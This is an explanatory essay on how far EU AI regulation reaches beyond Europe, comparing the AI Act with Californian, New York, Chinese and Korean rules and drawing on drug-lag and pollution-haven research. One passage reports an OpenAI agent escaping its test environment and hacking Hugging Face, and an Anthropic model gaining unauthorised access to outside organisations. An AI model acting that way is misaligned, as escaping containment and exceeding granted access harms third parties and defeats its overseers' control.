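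One country's rules can spread abroad when companies apply them voluntarily or when other governments adopt similar ones. When the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Microsoft offered the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Lawyers call this a *de facto* effect, because no other government required it. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which took them out of the law's reach. Brazil passed a similar privacy law that year, which is a *de jure* effect. Local authorities can enforce a law like Brazil's, whereas a company can withdraw a voluntary practice at any time.

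### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied an extended version of Bradford's conditions to a draft of the EU's AI Act. They expected parts of the law to have both effects. The record since then has been mixed, and their main prediction is still untested.

Europe's market has been valuable enough to keep the leading AI developers there. A few multinational companies supply most of Europe's AI, and in the first five months of 2026 the four largest Western ones released all their public models there without delay.

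The EU has weakened the second condition, strictness. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies were most likely to follow European rules worldwide for "high-risk" uses, such as medical devices and software that manages workers. In July 2026 the EU postponed those rules to 2027 and 2028, so companies don't have to follow them yet.

The EU's capacity to enforce its AI rules is uneven. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. National authorities will handle much of the enforcement for high-risk uses. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the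 Commission whom to contact about it.

Demand also has to be inelastic, meaning that customers keep buying even if compliance makes a product more expensive or less useful. This has to be true outside Europe too, because a company won't sell the European version elsewhere if it would lose customers. Demand for AI is probably less inelastic than it was in 2022, because a dissatisfied customer in Brazil can now switch to a cheap Chinese model. But most users never notice whether a developer tested a model before release, so a company should lose few customers by following testing rules.

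Making separate versions for different markets costs much more under some rules than others. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that some requirements force a company to change a product early in development, so limiting the change to one market would mean maintaining two products. No developer wants to pay for a second frontier training run just for Europe, so a rule that changes how a company trains or tests a model should affect users everywhere. But a company can add a label or switch off a feature for European users alone. By June 2026, Apple had designed a separate European version of its new assistant. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), Apple proposed this version to satisfy the EU's competition rules, and postponed the launch on iPhones when the Commission did not accept it.

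Even where companies follow European rules worldwide, it is hard to show that they do so because of those rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but they were already testing for dangerous abilities voluntarily.

### Which governments have copied the EU?

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways for a law to spread between governments. Officials may copy a foreign law they admire or agree to common rules in international talks. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, so that local rivals bear the same costs. The EU can also apply pressure through trade.

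South Korea is the clearest candidate so far for a country following the EU's AI rules. Since January 2026 its AI law has set extra duties for "high-impact" uses and required large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, as the EU does. Siegmann and Anderljung correctly thought the US federal government was unlikely to follow the EU, and thought California was more likely to. California did pass a law in 2025 requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, but it drew on the companies' own practice at least as much as on the EU's rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the EU was looking towards a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections.

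China's rules have also affected users abroad, few of whom chose this. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Chinese developers have to follow domestic rules on political content, and the most likely explanation is that DeepSeek trained its models to comply and the effects of that training remained in the weights it published.

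### What the EU requires in December 2026

On paper, the AI Act reaches far beyond the EU. It applies to any provider that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges. It also covers a foreign company's AI system if people in the EU use its output. Both rules appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

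The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

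The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, left these duties almost unchanged. According to the law firm Cooley, the law's main changes are later deadlines for high-risk uses, new bans and various simplifications.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. |
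| Telling people that they are talking to an AI, and disclosing deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | In force for new systems since August 2026 and for older ones since 2 December |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | New in the Omnibus, in force since 2 December |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Postponed by 16 months to December 2027 |
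| High-risk AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as toys | Postponed by a year to August 2028 |

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission's spokesman mentioned recalls publicly in September, after AI agents had caused incidents, and that such a public mention was new.

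### Development, release or use

Laws on advanced AI differ in what brings a company under them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies when a company trains an advanced model, while the EU's rules apply when it supplies one. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public there.

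| Law | What triggers its duties | Which companies it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supplying a general-purpose model in the EU | All providers, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| California, in force since January 2026 | Training a frontier model, with further duties at release | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue. |
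| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in the state | Large developers, defined much as in California |
| China's generative AI measures, in force since August 2023 | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Chinese and foreign providers of such services |

California's law goes furthest in covering how companies use AI models internally. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in this use, even for models they never release. But the law doesn't specify what connection a developer needs to California. This hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have their headquarters there, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou.

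China can enforce its AI rules against foreign services by blocking those that break them, without having to collect fines. Chinese regulators have much less interest in what a Chinese developer's model does abroad, so Ethiopian users of DeepSeek can't count on them for protection.

Followers can escape some of these laws because they need less computation than the leader did to reach a given capability. If a follower needs only an eleventh as much, as Epoch AI estimated for Moonshot, it could match a model that took 10^26 operations by using about 9 × 10^24, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Zhipu would also have fallen below California's revenue threshold in 2025. The Commission can designate a model individually even if it is below the European computation threshold, but it first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

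### A closed model on sale everywhere

The rules work best on a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Claude, because its developer could lose European customers and be fined a share of its turnover. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, the developer could switch the model off for Europe the same day.

People elsewhere benefit from only some of the safety measures that one country's AI rules produce. If European testers found that a model helped with biological weapons and the developer retrained it, users in Ethiopia would get the safer model too, but they would not be protected by a filter applied only to European accounts.

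The law is less clear about models that a company is still testing or uses only internally. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report on two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, and it demanded more. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

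The Act's text supports arguments on both sides. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, which arguably includes an agent breaking into another company's systems. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) also treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and counts internal use as supply if it is essential to a product or service for others. But the guidelines aren't binding. As the Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

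### A model withheld from Europe

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that Anthropic kept the model from the EU just days after OpenAI had shared a comparable one with European authorities. As long as Anthropic didn't supply Mythos to anyone in the EU, the EU had little legal power over it. European officials could ask for access but couldn't demand it as a condition of sale.

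Yet Europeans were still exposed to the model's risks. Its users could find flaws in software that European hospitals run, and a thief could have used a stolen copy against Europeans. Withholding a model from a country therefore deprives it of a defensive tool and its regulators of their authority, without removing the danger.

The Act's reach probably widened in June, when Anthropic extended access to organisations in countries including Germany, France and Italy. The Act covers supply in the course of business even if it is free, so giving the model to a German company should count as supply.

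A developer can also choose to keep its model out of the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if its terms clearly exclude the EU, it is not responsible when someone else brings the model in. The company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the provider instead. A Belgian start-up that did this could therefore take on duties meant for the developer, such as summarising the training data, which it never saw and may be unable to describe.

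The US government has more control than the EU over whether Europeans can use American models. Its order in June took Fable 5 away from customers everywhere for almost three weeks, which no European rule has done.

### An open model from a company with no European office

DeepSeek has no office in the EU. When its chatbot became popular in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) notes that Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but that people could still freely download the model's weights, including from Hugging Face.

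The AI Act does cover such a company, because uploading a model for download in the EU counts as supplying it there. But it may require very little of the company. DeepSeek's R1 builds on V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter in use for each training token), that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold for systemic risk. R1's licence is also free and open, which exempts DeepSeek from documenting the model and from appointing a European representative. Unless the Commission designated R1 individually, the Act would require only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

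All the duties would apply to a larger open model, but the Commission would struggle to enforce them against a company with no European assets. It could press Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, to remove the files, but they would soon be available on other sites.

European authorities can still regulate the hospitals, banks and software firms that use the model, because regulators can find them and they have something to lose, but the authorities have much less power over criminals. Under the guidelines' suggested threshold, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

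### Do safety rules delay new technology?

Rules can themselves cause lags between countries. The best-known evidence is the "drug lag" in American medicine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain over the following decade. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many came to Britain first as came to America first. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in America.

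The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he found no sign that the share of useless ones had dropped. He estimated that the law hurt patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines would have.

Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins disputed Peltzman's method for judging whether drugs were effective. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. So the American law probably slowed new drugs, but part of the decline had other causes, such as scientists running out of easy discoveries.

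Genetically modified crops, which take an average of 16.5 years from discovery to approval, suggest that quicker approval can help a country catch up. WIPO reports that genetically modified cotton reached 80% of cotton-growing land in about ten years in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals. South African farmers and regulators could also learn from American experience, and seed companies had already developed the crop, so faster approval explains only some of the difference.

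GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compared 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK. Regulation was the most likely main cause in 56 of these 68 cases. Most of those 56 involved data protection law, especially limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but this is only weak evidence that the Act won't cause delays, because its rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

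GovAI inferred the causes of the delays from public sources, and companies in a dispute with regulators have a reason to blame regulation. Meta, which has fought European authorities over personal data, delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, far more than the average. The same data protection laws had milder effects in Britain, which GovAI attributes to lighter enforcement and quicker guidance. A country may therefore be able to shorten such delays by explaining its rules sooner, without weakening them.

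The delays have also been short where they mattered most. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the world's best model, but software developers there had access from the start. By mid-2026 a much larger share of people used AI in France than in the United States, so late launches have evidently not kept Europeans from using AI.

### When is waiting worth it?

The value of a delay depends on how likely a serious flaw is and whether the extra time would reveal it. Suppose a diagnostic system would prevent 200 deaths a year in a country if it works, and trials would delay it by six months. There is a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill 1,000 patients before anyone noticed, and the trials would have an 80% chance of catching that flaw. Waiting would lead to 95 deaths on average (100 × 0.95) and prevent 40 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.8), so the country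 should not wait. If the chance of a flaw is 20%, waiting would lead to 80 deaths and prevent 160.

Real regulators rarely know these numbers, but researchers have estimated them for drugs after the fact. In the 1990s drug companies began paying fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that earlier access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had taken at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, also in 2008, found that drugs approved just before the agency's new deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems. Hiring more reviewers and tightening deadlines both speed up decisions, but tighter deadlines may cause reviewers to miss more safety problems.

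Regulators tend to prefer delay, because the public can identify the victims of a bad drug but not the people who would have lived if a good one had arrived sooner. With AI, governments are also likely to require too little testing. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the deaths might be in other countries, and a government that counts only its own losses would ignore them. The case for waiting is strong for that kind of danger but weak for a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, which a company can correct after release.

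### Would developers move somewhere laxer?

Opponents of AI regulation often warn that strict rules will drive developers abroad. Economists have studied a similar fear about pollution for decades. According to the "pollution haven" hypothesis, factories move to countries with weak environmental laws and then export their goods back.

Early studies found little sign of this, partly because they compared countries that differed in many other ways. Later work found a real but limited effect. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986, and found that imports rose most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most. But for most industries these costs matter less than wages, transport and being near customers. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier also found that the dirtiest industries are often the hardest to move.

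An industry that moves abroad to avoid a rule can take its harm with it. The United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, and companies shifted some recycling of old car batteries to Mexico. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that babies born near the Mexican plants then had lower birth weights.

An AI developer can't escape the EU's rules by moving, because the rules depend on where it sells. The comparison with pollution fits laws that apply to development, such as California's. For now, California's law gives developers little reason to leave, because it mostly requires reports and published plans, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on computing power about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

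Stricter rules might lead companies to move abroad. A law that delayed the training of a company's next model by a year would cost it far more than paperwork does. Researchers can relocate within months, but a developer also needs a huge supply of chips and electricity, which few places can offer. The United Arab Emirates, where large data centres are being built, could be one of them, although the company would still need the US government's permission to send the most advanced chips there.
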